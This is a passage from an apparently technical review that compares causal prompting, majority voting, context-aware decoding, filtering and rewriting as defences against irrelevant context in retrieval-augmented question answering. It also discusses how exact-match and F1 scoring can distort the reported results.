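"Marie" wins with 0.625, although "Jaret" led the plain vote by 22 to 18. The result depends on the corrections in the largest cluster. "Jaret" would have won if 17% or fewer of that cluster's new answers had been "Marie" and the rest "Jaret".

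If every chain in a cluster gives the same answer and re-prompting changes no answers, the weighted vote is identical to a plain one. CP can therefore change the winner only if re-prompting changes an answer or a representative's answer differs from those of other chains in its cluster.

The second happened in a maths example from Zhang and colleagues. A merchant can buy $5,000 of jewellery that will rise in value by 2.5% or $8,000 of gadgets that will rise by 1.2%. The larger profit is $125, but 19 of the 40 chains (47.5%) answered $96 and only 18 answered $125. CP chose $125 by 0.755 to 0.1725. Most of this shift occurred before the model corrected anything, because the representatives that answered $96 stood for clusters containing only 17.5% of the chains. This happened to help, but the method does not ensure that representatives are more accurate than the chains they replace.

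Their HotpotQA example asks for the husband of the prominent Walton family member who died after John Walton's death in 2005. She was Helen Walton, so the answer is Sam Walton.

| Answer | Share of plain vote | CP score |
|---|---|---|
| John | 0.325 | 0.1925 |
| Sam Walton | 0.300 | 0.3200 |
| John Walton | 0.225 | 0.2925 |

CP returned the right answer in this example only because it counted "John" and "John Walton", two names for the same person, as separate wrong answers. If the two are combined, the wrong answer wins the plain vote by 0.55 to 0.30 and CP's vote by 0.485 to 0.32. Zhang and colleagues present the example as a case where CP overturns a wrong majority, but CP only narrowed the gap.

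### CFD-Prompting: clusters and edited documents

CFD-Prompting, from Zhao and colleagues, combines clustering with counterfactual contexts. It samples 30 chains and groups them into five clusters, each with one representative. The model then picks the five names most relevant to the question, ranks and weights them, and suggests a substitute for each. Each of the five counterfactual contexts replaces four of these names and keeps the fifth. A context's weight is proportional to the product of the weights of its four replaced names, so the context that keeps the least relevant name has the largest weight.

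For each context, the model writes a batch of new chains. An encoder judges which of them resemble a given representative, and the method counts how many of those reach a different answer. Suppose the model writes $L$ chains for a context with weight $w$. If $S$ of them resemble the representative, and $D$ of those $S$ reach a different answer, the context contributes

$$w \times \frac{S}{L} \times \frac{D}{S} = w \times \frac{D}{L}$$

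If eight of ten new chains resemble the representative and six of those eight change the answer, the contribution is 0.6 times the context's weight. CFD-Prompting gives a higher score to reasoning that stays similar while its answer changes with the documents. DeCoT's test is similar, but it keeps the old chains instead of generating new ones for the edited documents, as CFD-Prompting does.

Zhao and colleagues present this score as an estimate of a causal effect. The fraction $D/S$ measures how often the answer changes, but their formula uses it as $P(A \mid c, q, e)$, the probability of answer $A$ given the chain, question and documents. If every similar chain still gives "Marie", the probability of "Marie" is 1, but their estimate is 0. The final score is therefore not a probability of the answer, and the term for a cluster does not refer to a particular answer. To rank answers, the method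 presumably adds up the scores of the clusters whose representatives give the same answer.

Counting changed answers also doesn't distinguish sensible changes from random ones. Suppose an edited biography gives the actress's name as Kerry Anne Butler. A change from "Marie" to "Anne" would show that the model followed the documents and a change to "Jaret" would not, but both count equally. A better test would check whether the new answer is correct for the edited documents.

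Another problem with the formula is that Zhao and colleagues drop the average over other questions, on the grounds that the question is fixed. That average is what removes the influence of the hidden trait, so without it the formula still averages over different documents but no longer corrects for hidden bias. In the smoking example, dropping it would mean using only the smokers' cancer rates of 20% and 15%, which would give 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 15% = 19.5%, the uncorrected rate for smokers.

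### ACPS: short sketches and fixed documents

Li and colleagues make the same simplification in ACPS. One of its sketches for the *Hairspray* question might read "cast → Kerry Butler → Marie". The method generates nine sketches at temperatures from 0 to 2 (a higher temperature makes the output more varied) and groups them into four clusters. As in CP, the prompt gives the model examples of faulty and corrected reasoning, and the model then improves the sketch that represents each cluster. It does this three times per cluster, and a weighted vote among the 12 answers decides the final one.

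The "adaptive" part of ACPS is a classifier that sorts questions by type, which helps determine whether ACPS uses the standard front-door formula or a conditional version that also accounts for documents. But ACPS keeps the documents fixed, so the extra term in the conditional version multiplies every candidate answer's score by the same number and doesn't change which answer is chosen. For a question with documents, ACPS is in effect a smaller version of CP with shorter reasoning.

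The sketches make ACPS more efficient, but they explain little of its lead over CP. On the original HotpotQA documents, ACPS led CP by about four EM points. When Li and colleagues put full chains of thought back into ACPS, its score fell by about one point, to 60.15. About three of the four points therefore came from something else, such as the encoder, the choice of examples, the sampling settings or chance.

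### Does the bias leave the reasoning alone?

Front-door adjustment fails if a hidden factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. Causal prompting uses the chain of thought as the mediator, so it has to assume that any model bias affecting the answer does not also affect the chain of thought. That assumption is hard to believe, because the same model writes both.

Zhang and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee it. They say that a more realistic set of confounders would be very difficult to handle, and that earlier work also assumes only one. They also argue on empirical grounds that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong at the last step, when deriving the answer. They add that sampling diverse chains makes one biased line of reasoning less likely to dominate, and that corrected examples help keep new bias out. Li and colleagues defend ACPS in much the same way.

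The point about the last step may be true, but it doesn't justify the assumption, because the last step is usually part of the chain. The Biohazard error appears in the chain's third step. In the Walton example, the claim that Helen was John's wife appears in the second step of one of the eight representatives. Diverse sampling helps when chains contain different mistakes, but it can't remove a bias that most of them share.

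Wu and colleagues acknowledge that chains may depend on the model's internal knowledge, and try to correct for this by treating the documents as an instrumental variable, something that changes the cause and can affect the outcome only through it. DeCoT's formula doesn't meet that condition. It keeps the chain fixed while it edits the documents, so the edits can change the answer only by a route other than the chain. For example, the Brooklyn chain still contains the claim that Biohazard formed in Brooklyn after the documents have been edited to move the band to Chicago. A model that strictly followed its written reasoning would keep answering "Brooklyn", so DeCoT would give this correct chain an effect of zero.

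Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks via Information-Gain Guided Front-Door Adjustment*, raise a similar objection to using chains of thought as mediators, and use sentences from the documents instead. Their method splits the question into simpler ones and scores each sentence by how much it helps a model predict the words of those questions. It highlights the top sentences in the prompt, samples several chains and takes a majority vote. They report better results than earlier causal methods on multi-step questions. But a model still writes the chains, so bias can still enter there. A distractor that shares the question's vocabulary might also score highly.

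Calling the bias a confounder has a more basic problem. A confounder must influence both the question and the answer, but a person or a dataset supplies the question, and the model's training doesn't affect which one they choose. Asking a model a question is therefore already an intervention. If the model usually gives the wrong answer "Jaret", then $P(\text{Jaret} \mid do(Q))$ is high, and a perfect estimate of the causal effect would favour that answer.

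These methods try to fix a different problem. Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a latent concept or implicit reasoning that the model follows instead of its written reasoning. Distrusting answers produced this way is reasonable, but it requires separating two routes from the question to the answer, one through sound reasoning and one that bypasses it, which is different from removing a confounder.

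The methods may still work, because asking a model to correct its reasoning, or checking whether its answer depends on the documents, could be useful without the causal theory. Experiments are needed to show whether they help.

### Do these checks explain the stability?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the small performance drops of DeCoT and CFD-Prompting on SciQ to counterfactual contexts. The results partly fit this explanation, because CP, which does not edit documents, lost more performance after irrelevant context was injected. But CP had the smallest drop in F1 when sentences were shuffled, and the three methods differ in many other ways.

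The HotpotQA results limit the claim further. ACPS scored highest there without editing any documents, and DeCoT lost 24 points of exact match when one item was replaced. The explanation for SciQ could still hold, because the replacement probably removed evidence. If the documents no longer contain the fact that Biohazard came from Brooklyn, swapping names in them can't identify a reasoning chain that took the fact from them. Counterfactual contexts might therefore protect against added text but not help when evidence is missing.

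An ablation, which removes one component of a method and measures the effect, could test this. Zhao and colleagues ran several with LLaMA-3-8B, but only on the original documents:

| Version | SciQ EM | HotpotQA EM |
|---|---|---|
| Full CFD-Prompting | 63.12 | 47.80 |
| Names chosen at random | 60.57 | 44.80 |
| Least relevant names chosen | 60.18 | 40.85 |
| Encoder without fine-tuning | 62.24 | 45.98 |
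| No clustering | 62.47 | 46.12 |
| Self-consistency, for comparison | 60.86 | 36.30 |

The choice of names seems to matter. With names chosen at random, CFD-Prompting did no better on SciQ than a plain majority vote. On HotpotQA, even the version with the least relevant names beat the majority vote by 4.5 points, so other parts of the method also contributed. All of these versions still use counterfactual contexts.

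Differences of a few points in the table may be due to chance. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of initial chains from 30 to 40, CFD-Prompting's F1 on SciQ fell from 79.65 to 76.45, but with 50 chains it was 79.79. There is no obvious reason why 40 chains should be worse than 30 or 50.

The ablations of the other two voting methods also use the original documents. With GPT-3.5-turbo on HotpotQA, removing the weights lowered ACPS from 61.31 EM to 55.87, only a point above self-consistency. For CP with LLaMA-3-8B on HotpotQA, self-consistency scored 52.7, a plain vote over the 80 corrected answers scored 55.1, and the full method scored 58.5. Correction without weighting therefore accounted for about two-fifths of CP's lead over self-consistency on HotpotQA. It accounted for none of the lead on MuSiQue, where the unweighted version scored 41.29 and self-consistency scored 41.37.

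These results show which parts of the methods raise accuracy when the documents are intact. But a part can raise accuracy equally on intact and altered documents, which leaves the drop in accuracy between them unchanged. To measure stability, Zhao and colleagues would need to repeat their ablations on SciQ-Injected, and Li and colleagues would need to repeat theirs on their altered versions of HotpotQA. A more direct test would be to sample one set of reasoning chains from the altered documents and compare the answers that a plain vote and each causal score select from it, so that any difference would come from the selection rule.

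CP's own robustness tests are mixed. Zhang and colleagues used altered versions of three language tasks, and these are the accuracies of LLaMA-3-8B:

| Task | Self-consistency, original | Altered | Drop | CP, original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment towards one aspect of a product | 80.56 | 73.53 | 7.03 | 79.78 | 78.69 | 1.09 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 76.17 | 57.16 | 19.01 | 76.67 | 58.62 | 18.05 |
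| Checking a claim against evidence | 93.40 | 79.10 | 14.30 | 95.40 | 82.30 | 13.10 |

CP was much steadier on the sentiment task, where some alterations add an opposite opinion about another aspect, much like a distractor. On the other two tasks, its drop was only about a point smaller. Some alterations in the second task add meaningless sentences, but Zhang and colleagues combine them with changes to numbers and keywords, so the effect of added text alone is unclear. Their HotpotQA test doesn't measure distraction, because they gave the model only the supporting passages.

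### The cost of choosing

Causal methods generate much more text than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and some of their advantage could come from the extra attempts. These are the settings in the papers that introduced them:

| Method | Initial chains or sketches | Further work per question | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoT | 5 | 75 checks (5 chains × 15 contexts) | Documents |
| CP | 40 | 80 corrected answers | Worked examples |
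| CFD-Prompting | 30 | New chains for 5 contexts, number not stated | Documents |
| ACPS | 9 | 12 corrected answers | Worked examples |

DeCoT and CFD-Prompting also need the model to pick out names and suggest substitutes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, self-consistency used 40 chains and no second stage, so CP produced three times as many outputs. CP's second-stage prompts are also longer, because they include the reasoning the model has to improve. Wu and colleagues did not compare DeCoT with self-consistency. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many votes self-consistency used on SciQ, so its larger drop there may partly be due to having fewer votes.

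Zhang and colleagues address this objection for CP. They ran self-consistency with between 1 and 100 votes on LLaMA-3-8B. To vary how much computation CP used, they applied its second stage only to questions where the most popular answer's share of the votes was below a threshold. CP scored higher than self-consistency for the same number of arithmetic operations, and self-consistency levelled off while CP continued to improve. This is good evidence that CP does more than add votes, at least on intact inputs.

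The comparison leaves out some of what CP requires. CP needs a training set of faulty and corrected reasoning, and when a dataset had no worked solutions, Zhang and colleagues used known answers to produce the corrections. They also fine-tuned a separate encoder for each model and task. Self-consistency needs no training set or fine-tuned encoder, and someone with a new collection of documents may not have the training data CP needs.

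ACPS avoids the encoder training and uses far fewer samples. On HotpotQA, its sketches typically take fewer than three steps, while full chains often take more than six. Li and colleagues found ACPS more accurate than CP under token limits of up to 500, but they did not include self-consistency in that comparison.

No study has given self-consistency and CFD-Prompting the same amount of computation on altered documents. Doing so on SciQ-Injected would show how much of the gap between their performance drops self-consistency could close with more votes.

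## Do voting, filtering and rewriting the context protect the answer?

Measures simpler than causal prompting can each protect some answers but spoil others. A majority vote removes mistakes that vary between outputs but keeps those that most outputs share. Context-aware decoding strengthens whatever answer the documents suggest, right or wrong. Filtering and rewriting can undo much of the harm from irrelevant text, but they sometimes remove evidence too.

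### Majority voting

Self-consistency returns the most common answer among $n$ sampled chains of thought. If chain $i$ gives the answer $A_i$, the result is

$$\hat{A} = \arg\max_A \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[A_i = A]$$

Suppose that only two answers are plausible and that each chain reaches the right one independently with the same probability. A vote among 11 chains then does this:

| Chance that one chain is right | Chance that the vote is right |
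|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 40% | 25% |

If irrelevant text lowers a single chain's accuracy from 90% to 70%, the vote loses only 8 points. The same 20-point drop from 60% to 40% lowers the vote's accuracy by about 50 points. Voting therefore reduces the loss when most chains still reach the right answer, but increases it once a wrong answer becomes the most common.

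The SciQ injection was probably mild enough for voting to offset much of its effect. All the evidence stayed in the passage, so many chains could still find the answer. Self-consistency lost 4.12 points of exact match, compared with 6.54 for a single chain of thought.

Replacing an item in the HotpotQA documents had the opposite result, with self-consistency losing 26.17 EM points, the largest drop of the eight methods. If the *Hairspray* documents lose Kerry Butler's biography, extra chains can't supply her middle name, and most of them may make the same wrong guess, such as "Jaret". The vote would then return "Jaret" every time, whereas a single chain would occasionally guess right. This could explain why self-consistency finished 2.78 points below CoT, although a gap that small may be chance.

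Most of the 17-point difference between their drops, however, is simply self-consistency's 14-point lead on the original documents, where CoT's score is suspiciously low.

Song and Tavanapong (2024), in *How Much Do Prompting Methods Help LLMs on Quantitative Reasoning*, tested voting against different kinds of irrelevant sentence. They added one sentence to each of 1,200 school maths problems and gave the problems to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one problem, Claire makes a 3-egg omelette every morning, and the question asks how many dozens of eggs she will eat in four weeks. The added sentence might be unrelated ("There are 15 TVs"), copy a sentence in the problem (Scott makes a 23-egg omelette every morning), or copy the question (Scott will eat 2 dozen eggs in four weeks). These are average accuracies, with 10 outputs per vote:

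| Added sentence | CoT (%) | CoT, vote (%) | Least-to-most (%) | Least-to-most, vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 80.8 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 88.8 |
| Resembles the problem | 70.5 | 75.5 | 68.0 | 77.1 |
| Resembles the question | 65.8 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 74.6 |

With CoT, voting added about 5 points for the first two kinds of sentence but only about 1 for sentences that resembled the question, perhaps because many chains may adopt the answer such a sentence suggests. But voting on least-to-most outputs, where the model first splits the problem into smaller ones, added 7 points for the same sentences. Whether chains share an error evidently depends on how the model reasons as well as on the distractor. Song and Tavanapong did not run the votes on the original problems, so their results don't show how much distractors reduce accuracy when voting is used.

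### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed context-aware decoding (CAD) for models that ignore their documents. (Their paper is separate from the GSM-IC study by Shi, Chen and colleagues.) At each step, CAD runs the model with the documents $c$ and again without them, then compares the raw scores, or logits, for each possible next token $y_t$. With $x$ as the question and $y_{<t}$ as the answer so far, it draws the next token from

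$$\text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

If a token has probability $p_c$ with the documents and $p_0$ without them, CAD gives it a new probability proportional to $p_c\,(p_c/p_0)^\alpha$. The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction, and CAD is the same as ordinary decoding when $\alpha = 0$.

In an example from the paper, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won two. Invented probabilities, with $\alpha = 1$ and each answer treated as one token, illustrate how CAD can correct this error. They also illustrate how CAD can go wrong on the *Hairspray* question if the prompt includes a biography of Marissa Jaret Winokur.

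| Question | Answer | Without documents | With documents | After CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup wins | Two | 80% | 50% | 16% |
| World Cup wins | Three | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| *Hairspray* | Marie | 30% | 55% | 39% |
| *Hairspray* | Jaret | 10% | 40% | 61% |

In the *Hairspray* case, ordinary decoding would favour "Marie". The documents raise the probability of "Jaret" fourfold and that of "Marie" less than twofold, so CAD puts "Jaret" ahead. The formula doesn't measure whether a passage is relevant or true. Shi, Han and colleagues point out that text does no harm if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The risk therefore comes from distractors that suggest an answer.

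Their question-answering tests couldn't reveal this problem, because the model was supposed to trust the documents. One dataset, NQ-Swap, replaces the right answer in each document with a random name and counts that name as correct. CAD raised LLaMA-30B's exact match score on it from 9.6 to 37.7. With the original, reliable documents, CAD raised the same model's score from 23.8 to 34.0 but lowered FLAN-T5 XXL's from 85.5 to 82.5.

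In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) chose questions that a model answered correctly and confidently from memory, then added a short distractor passage suggesting a wrong answer of the same type, such as a nearby year. CAD and two adaptive versions of it gave these passages too much weight and got many of the questions wrong.

CAD sometimes went wrong even when the passage was correct. Asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, a model answered "Michael Gambon" both from memory and when given a passage that named him, but CAD changed the answer to "Richard Harris". This probably happened because the model was already confident in Gambon, so dividing by $p_0$ penalised his name heavily, and a small rise in another name's probability was enough to put that name ahead.

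Distractors also reduced the number of right answers under ordinary decoding in all five models that Tao and Agrawal tested, including GPT-5.2. They could not test CAD on GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's service does not provide the token scores that CAD needs.

On SciQ, however, CAD lost only 1.13 points after injection. The passage still contained the evidence, and CAD strengthens the effect of evidence as well as distractors. If the evidence changed the model's probabilities more than the added sentence did, CAD would have increased the right answer's lead. On HotpotQA, CAD could not do this once the evidence was gone, and it lost 23.55 points.

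Several later methods adjust the strength of the correction. *AdaCAD*, as *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes it, sets $\alpha$ at each step according to how far the predictions with and without documents differ. A persuasive distractor also makes them differ, so this doesn't remove the problem. The method that Tao and Agrawal propose chooses between three options for each token:

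- If the two sets of predictions agree and the model is confident without the documents, it ignores the documents.
- Otherwise, if the model is confident with the documents, it uses ordinary decoding with them.
- If neither condition holds, it uses a form of CAD.

This method gave the best overall accuracy on all three open models in the controlled tests. The second rule would still accept a distractor that makes the model confident in a wrong answer.

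The quality of the search results matters for the same reason. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that a CAD-like method using one passage beat most other decoding methods on questions about images when the search results were good, but performed much worse as those results deteriorated. CAD also takes twice as long as ordinary decoding, according to *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024).

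### Filtering with an entailment model

An early test of filtering shows both its benefit and its cost. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, used Llama-2-13B, which split each multi-step question into simpler ones and received a passage for each from a search program. Their filter was a small entailment model, a program that judges whether one text follows from another. It worked like this:

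1. Llama answered the question once with the passages and once from memory.
2. The entailment model checked whether the passages supported the first answer and the intermediate answers leading to it.
3. If they did, the pipeline kept that answer. If not, it returned the answer from memory.

Llama could name Steve Burton from memory as the actor who plays Jason on *General Hospital*. But it answered incorrectly when the search program gave it a passage about the actor Jason Gerhardt, who played Cooper Barrett. A filter that rejected the passage restored the correct answer.

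To simulate a failed search, Yoran and colleagues replaced each passage with one for a different question, which removed the evidence as well as adding irrelevant text. They tried four prompts, whose worked examples contained either no passages, top search results, low-ranked results or a mix of both kinds of results. They measured F1 on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions such as where Isabella of Bourbon's father died. With no passages at all, Llama scored 32.0.

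| Passages in the worked examples | Random passage | Random, filter on | Top passage | Top, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 |
| Top result | 13.7 | 32.0 | 51.6 | 38.3 |
| Low-ranked result | 21.3 | 32.2 | 51.6 | 39.2 |
| Mixture | 17.5 | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 |

Random passages did the most harm when the worked examples contained top results, lowering the score from 32.0 to 13.7. Because those examples showed only passages that were likely to help, they may have taught the model to rely on any passage it received. Some of the lost points came from questions the model didn't answer. In an analysis of random passages on this dataset, Llama reached no final answer within the five-step limit for 37% of questions, usually because it got stuck in a loop.

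The filter restored the score to 32.0 by returning the pipeline to its answers from memory, which had scored 32.0, but it could not recover the missing evidence.

With the top search result, the filter lowered the best prompt's score from 56.0 to 39.9, removing about two-thirds of the 24 points the passages had added. The entailment model rated support as low for the answers to 83% of the questions, yet passages had raised the average score on those questions by 12 points. Yoran and colleagues read 25 cases from each dataset in which a passage had helped despite a low rating. The entailment model was wrong in about half of them. In at least a third of the others, the answer or the reasoning was correct but did not follow directly from the passage, partly because Llama can combine a passage with what it learned in training.

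Filtering did better where search was unhelpful. StrategyQA asks yes/no questions such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. Adding the top passage lowered Llama's score from 65.6 to 62.1, and the filter restored it.

### Training on mixed contexts

Yoran and colleagues also trained Llama to cope with bad passages. They fine-tuned it on about 1,500 examples made from 500 multi-step questions, attaching the top result, a low-ranked result or a random passage with equal probability. Training took less than four hours on one GPU. For comparison, they trained other copies without passages or with top results only. These are F1 scores on 2WikiMultihopQA:

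| Training examples | Random passage | Top passage |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 40.4 | 64.6 |
| Top results only | 37.5 | 66.7 |
| Mixed passages | 41.6 | 66.9 |

The copy trained and tested without passages scored 42.2, so random passages barely lowered the score of the copy trained on mixed passages. That copy also kept the full benefit of good passages, which the entailment filter did not.

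Practice on the task itself accounts for much of this. Even the copy trained without passages scored 40.4 when given random ones, compared with 27.0 for the best untrained prompt. The effect of including bad passages in training is clearest in the comparison with training on top results only. Including them raised the score by 4.1 points with random passages and did not lower it with top ones.

It is less certain that the skill transfers to new datasets. Yoran and colleagues tested this on Bamboogle, a small dataset they kept out of training. Given the top result, the copy trained on mixed passages scored 64.7, while untrained Llama scored 68.0 using the prompt whose examples had no passages. Given random passages, the trained copy scored higher, 43.6 to 39.5.

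### Rewriting the problem

Rewriting edits the text within passages instead of accepting or rejecting whole passages. *System 2 Attention* prompts the model to restate the context without irrelevant material, then has it answer from the restated version.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, used two prompts to remove irrelevant clauses from maths problems. The model first splits a problem into clauses and labels each one as relevant or irrelevant, with reasons. Given a second prompt, it rewrites the problem without the irrelevant clauses, then solves it. They tested the method on problems with an added sentence on the same topic, such as one in which a shirt seller insists that selling 7 shirts a day is the best way to maximise profit.

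| Model and solving method | Original problem (%) | Sentence added (%) | Added, then filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, CoT | 79.3 | 50.2 | 74.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, least-to-most | 73.4 | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16K, CoT | 77.8 | 55.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16K, least-to-most | 75.9 | 56.7 | 72.4 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, filtering recovered 25 of the 29 lost points on one version of GPT-3.5 but fewer than 10 of 23 on the other. A simple instruction to ignore irrelevant information lowered accuracy in seven of eight comparisons.

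A separate deletion step makes sense because a model can recognise irrelevant text and still use it. Jiang and colleagues looked at 538 problems that CoT solved without an added irrelevant sentence but got wrong with it. When they asked the model directly, it correctly identified the irrelevant sentence in 378 of them (70%).

The analysis step flagged something other than the added sentence in only 2.2% of cases, but every one of these problems contained something to remove. Jiang and colleagues do not report scores for filtering the original problems, where any deletion is a mistake.

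Song and Tavanapong did test this. Their method, Noise Reduction Prompting (NRP), asks the model to list irrelevant sentences, then gives it the full problem with those sentences marked as noise. A later version, NRP+, first extracts the subject and object of each sentence and checks which match the question. These are averages over their four datasets:

| Method | Original problems (%) | Sentence added (%) | Drop |
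|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 86.7 | 72.3 | 14.4 |
| Least-to-most | 84.6 | 72.4 | 12.2 |
| NRP | 84.5 | 82.6 | 1.9 |
| NRP+ | 87.0 | 82.1 | 4.9 |

NRP has the smallest drop partly because it does worse on the original problems. On the original GSM8K problems, it scored 70.3%, compared with 78.0% for CoT, because the model often listed sentences as noise when there was none. NRP+ avoided most of that loss, scoring 77.3%. On the altered GSM8K problems, a plain vote over CoT outputs scored 75.0%, higher than NRP (71.6%) and NRP+ (71.0%).

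These are maths problems, and questions about documents may be harder to rewrite safely. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) tested filtering on HotpotQA with small models from 2024. In its pipeline, the model answers a multiple-choice question, comments on whether that answer is right, then chooses a final answer after reading both the first answer and the comment. All three steps use the documents.

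On 352 questions that compare two things, Phi-3-mini's accuracy rose from 53.4% for its first answer to 80.7% for its last. The first figure is close to chance because the model had to pick one of two options without reasoning. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did almost as well as the full pipeline on HotpotQA, so most of the gain probably came from letting the model reason. The tests do not measure resistance to distractors, because Candussio supplied only the two evidence paragraphs.

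However, that makes them a good test of the harm filtering can do. Candussio measured which words most influenced the model's output and kept only the sentences containing them. On the comparison questions, this lowered Phi-3-mini's final accuracy from 80.7% to 67.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 87.2% to 78.5%. For a question about which of two mines is more valuable, the filter deleted the sentence about one of them, and the model reasonably replied that the context didn't contain the answer.

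On questions that link two paragraphs, filtering lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy on first answers from 52.1% to 9.7% but raised its accuracy on final answers from 87.9% to 96.1%. The rise may not reflect better reading, because a guess can be easier to get right when there is less text to choose from. For a question about the nationality of James Henry Miller's wife, the filter removed the text connecting Miller to the singer Peggy Seeger, but the model assumed that Seeger was his wife and correctly answered "American".

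Summarising the documents worked less well than filtering them. On 92 questions from WikiHop, another multi-step dataset, all three models that Candussio tested were least accurate with summarised documents. The summaries had to be under 500 words, so they may have left out details needed to answer the questions.

### When is removal worth the risk?

Filtering is riskiest for questions that need several passages, because a necessary passage may look irrelevant by itself. The *Hairspray* question doesn't mention Kerry Butler, so a filter that compares each passage with the question could easily discard her biography.

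Whether to remove text depends on how often there is something harmful to remove. Suppose a share $r$ of prompts contains distracting text. If removal gains $g$ points on those prompts and loses $k$ points on the rest, it raises average accuracy when

$$r > \frac{k}{g + k}$$

The results above give very different thresholds:

| Method and test | Gain with distracting text | Loss without it | Threshold |
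|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment filter, no passages in examples | 5.0 | 16.1 | 76% |
| Entailment filter, top results in examples | 18.3 | 13.3 | 42% |
| NRP instead of CoT, four maths datasets | 10.3 | 2.2 | 17% |
| NRP instead of CoT, GSM8K only | 7.0 | 7.7 | 52% |

With the best prompt on 2WikiMultihopQA, the entailment filter would help more than it hurts only if more than three-quarters of searches returned a random passage. No usable search program is that bad, but this simple calculation leaves out the partly relevant passages that real searches also return.

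All of these figures come from older models. If irrelevant text lowered a current model's accuracy by only one point, and NRP recovered that point but still lowered accuracy on problems without irrelevant text by an average of 2.2 points, more than two-thirds of problems would need to contain irrelevant text before NRP helped overall. The 2.2-point loss might also be smaller on a current model, which would probably make fewer mistakes about what to remove.

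## What can make exact match and F1 misleading?

Exact match (EM) and F1 compare words, so either score can change while the model's understanding of the documents stays the same. A right answer can score zero because the model phrased it differently, and a wrong name can get half credit because it shares a surname with the right one. These effects can be far larger than the drops in the robustness tests. In four papers, GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought prompting (CoT) has EM scores on HotpotQA ranging from 5.10 to 43.90.

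### Right answers lost at extraction

Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on CP, extract the text after "answer is", as Zhao and colleagues do, while Li and colleagues use a box. For the *Hairspray* question, suppose that a distractor changes how the model ends its reasoning. Under the "answer is" rule, these endings would score as follows:

| End of the output | Extracted text | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
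| The answer is Marie. | Marie | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is most likely Marie. | most likely Marie | 0 | 0.50 |
| The answer is Kerry Butler's middle name, Marie. | Kerry Butler's middle name, Marie | 0 | 0.33 |
| So her middle name must be Marie. | (nothing) | 0 | 0 |

All four give the right name, but only the first counts as an exact match.

A modest rise in formatting errors can therefore look like a failure to understand. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 95% of its outputs follow the expected format, whether or not the answer is right. Its EM is 57. If added text lowers the share in the expected format to 85%, EM falls to 51, although the model still answers 60% correctly. That 6-point drop is close to the 6.54 points that CoT lost when Zhao and colleagues injected irrelevant text into SciQ. They do not report how many outputs lacked the phrase.

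Answer-only prompting may be especially vulnerable because its worked examples show bare answers, so the model may never write "answer is". With the same LLaMA-3-8B model on HotpotQA, it scored 37.20 EM in Zhang and colleagues' paper and 3.20 in Zhao and colleagues'. The second score seems unlikely to reflect how well the model reads, since CoT without any documents scored 15.30 in the same table.

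### One method, four scores

These are the published scores for GPT-3.5 with CoT on HotpotQA, listed by the method each paper introduced:

| Paper | EM | F1 | Average F1 of answers that did not match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoT | 5.10 | 32.55 | 28.9 |
| CP | 11.70 | 16.49 | 5.4 |
| CFD-Prompting | 43.90 | 60.30 | 29.2 |
| ACPS | 40.54 | 58.60 | 30.4 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. Each exact match adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference between F1 and EM comes entirely from answers that aren't exact matches.

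The two low EM scores seem to have different causes. In the CP paper, answers that failed to match exactly shared almost no words with the reference. Wrong answers usually overlap more than that, so many outputs probably contained no text that the program could extract.

The effect of voting supports this. In that paper, self-consistency raised GPT-3.5's EM from 11.70 to 41.60, but raised the two LLaMA models' EM by only 4 or 5 points. Voting can recover answers lost to formatting if outputs without an extractable answer are left out of the count. Even if only a fifth of outputs contained the phrase, and outputs were independent, the chance that all 40 lacked it would be about 1 in 7,500.

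Formatting may also have exaggerated CP's advantage. On HotpotQA, CP led self-consistency by 16.6 points with GPT-3.5, but by only 5.8 with LLaMA-3 and 2.9 with LLaMA-2. If some questions still had few or no extractable answers among the 40, part of the GPT-3.5 lead came from CP's second stage producing answers in the right format.

In the DeCoT paper, by contrast, the extracted answers often contained some of the right words but almost never matched exactly. Wu and colleagues do not state their extraction rule, but their worked examples end with sentences such as "Therefore, the final answer is [Delhi]". If the program scored that whole sentence, a correct one-word answer would get an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.33.

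However, they can't have scored every dataset that way, because the same model and method reached 54.53 EM on SciQ and 22.30 on MuSiQue questions with at least four steps. Something specific to HotpotQA probably lowered the score. Two weaker models, Flan-T5 and LLaMA-2, had higher EM than GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA but lower F1. This would make sense if GPT-3.5 found more of the answers but added extra words to them.

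Other differences between the papers explain less:

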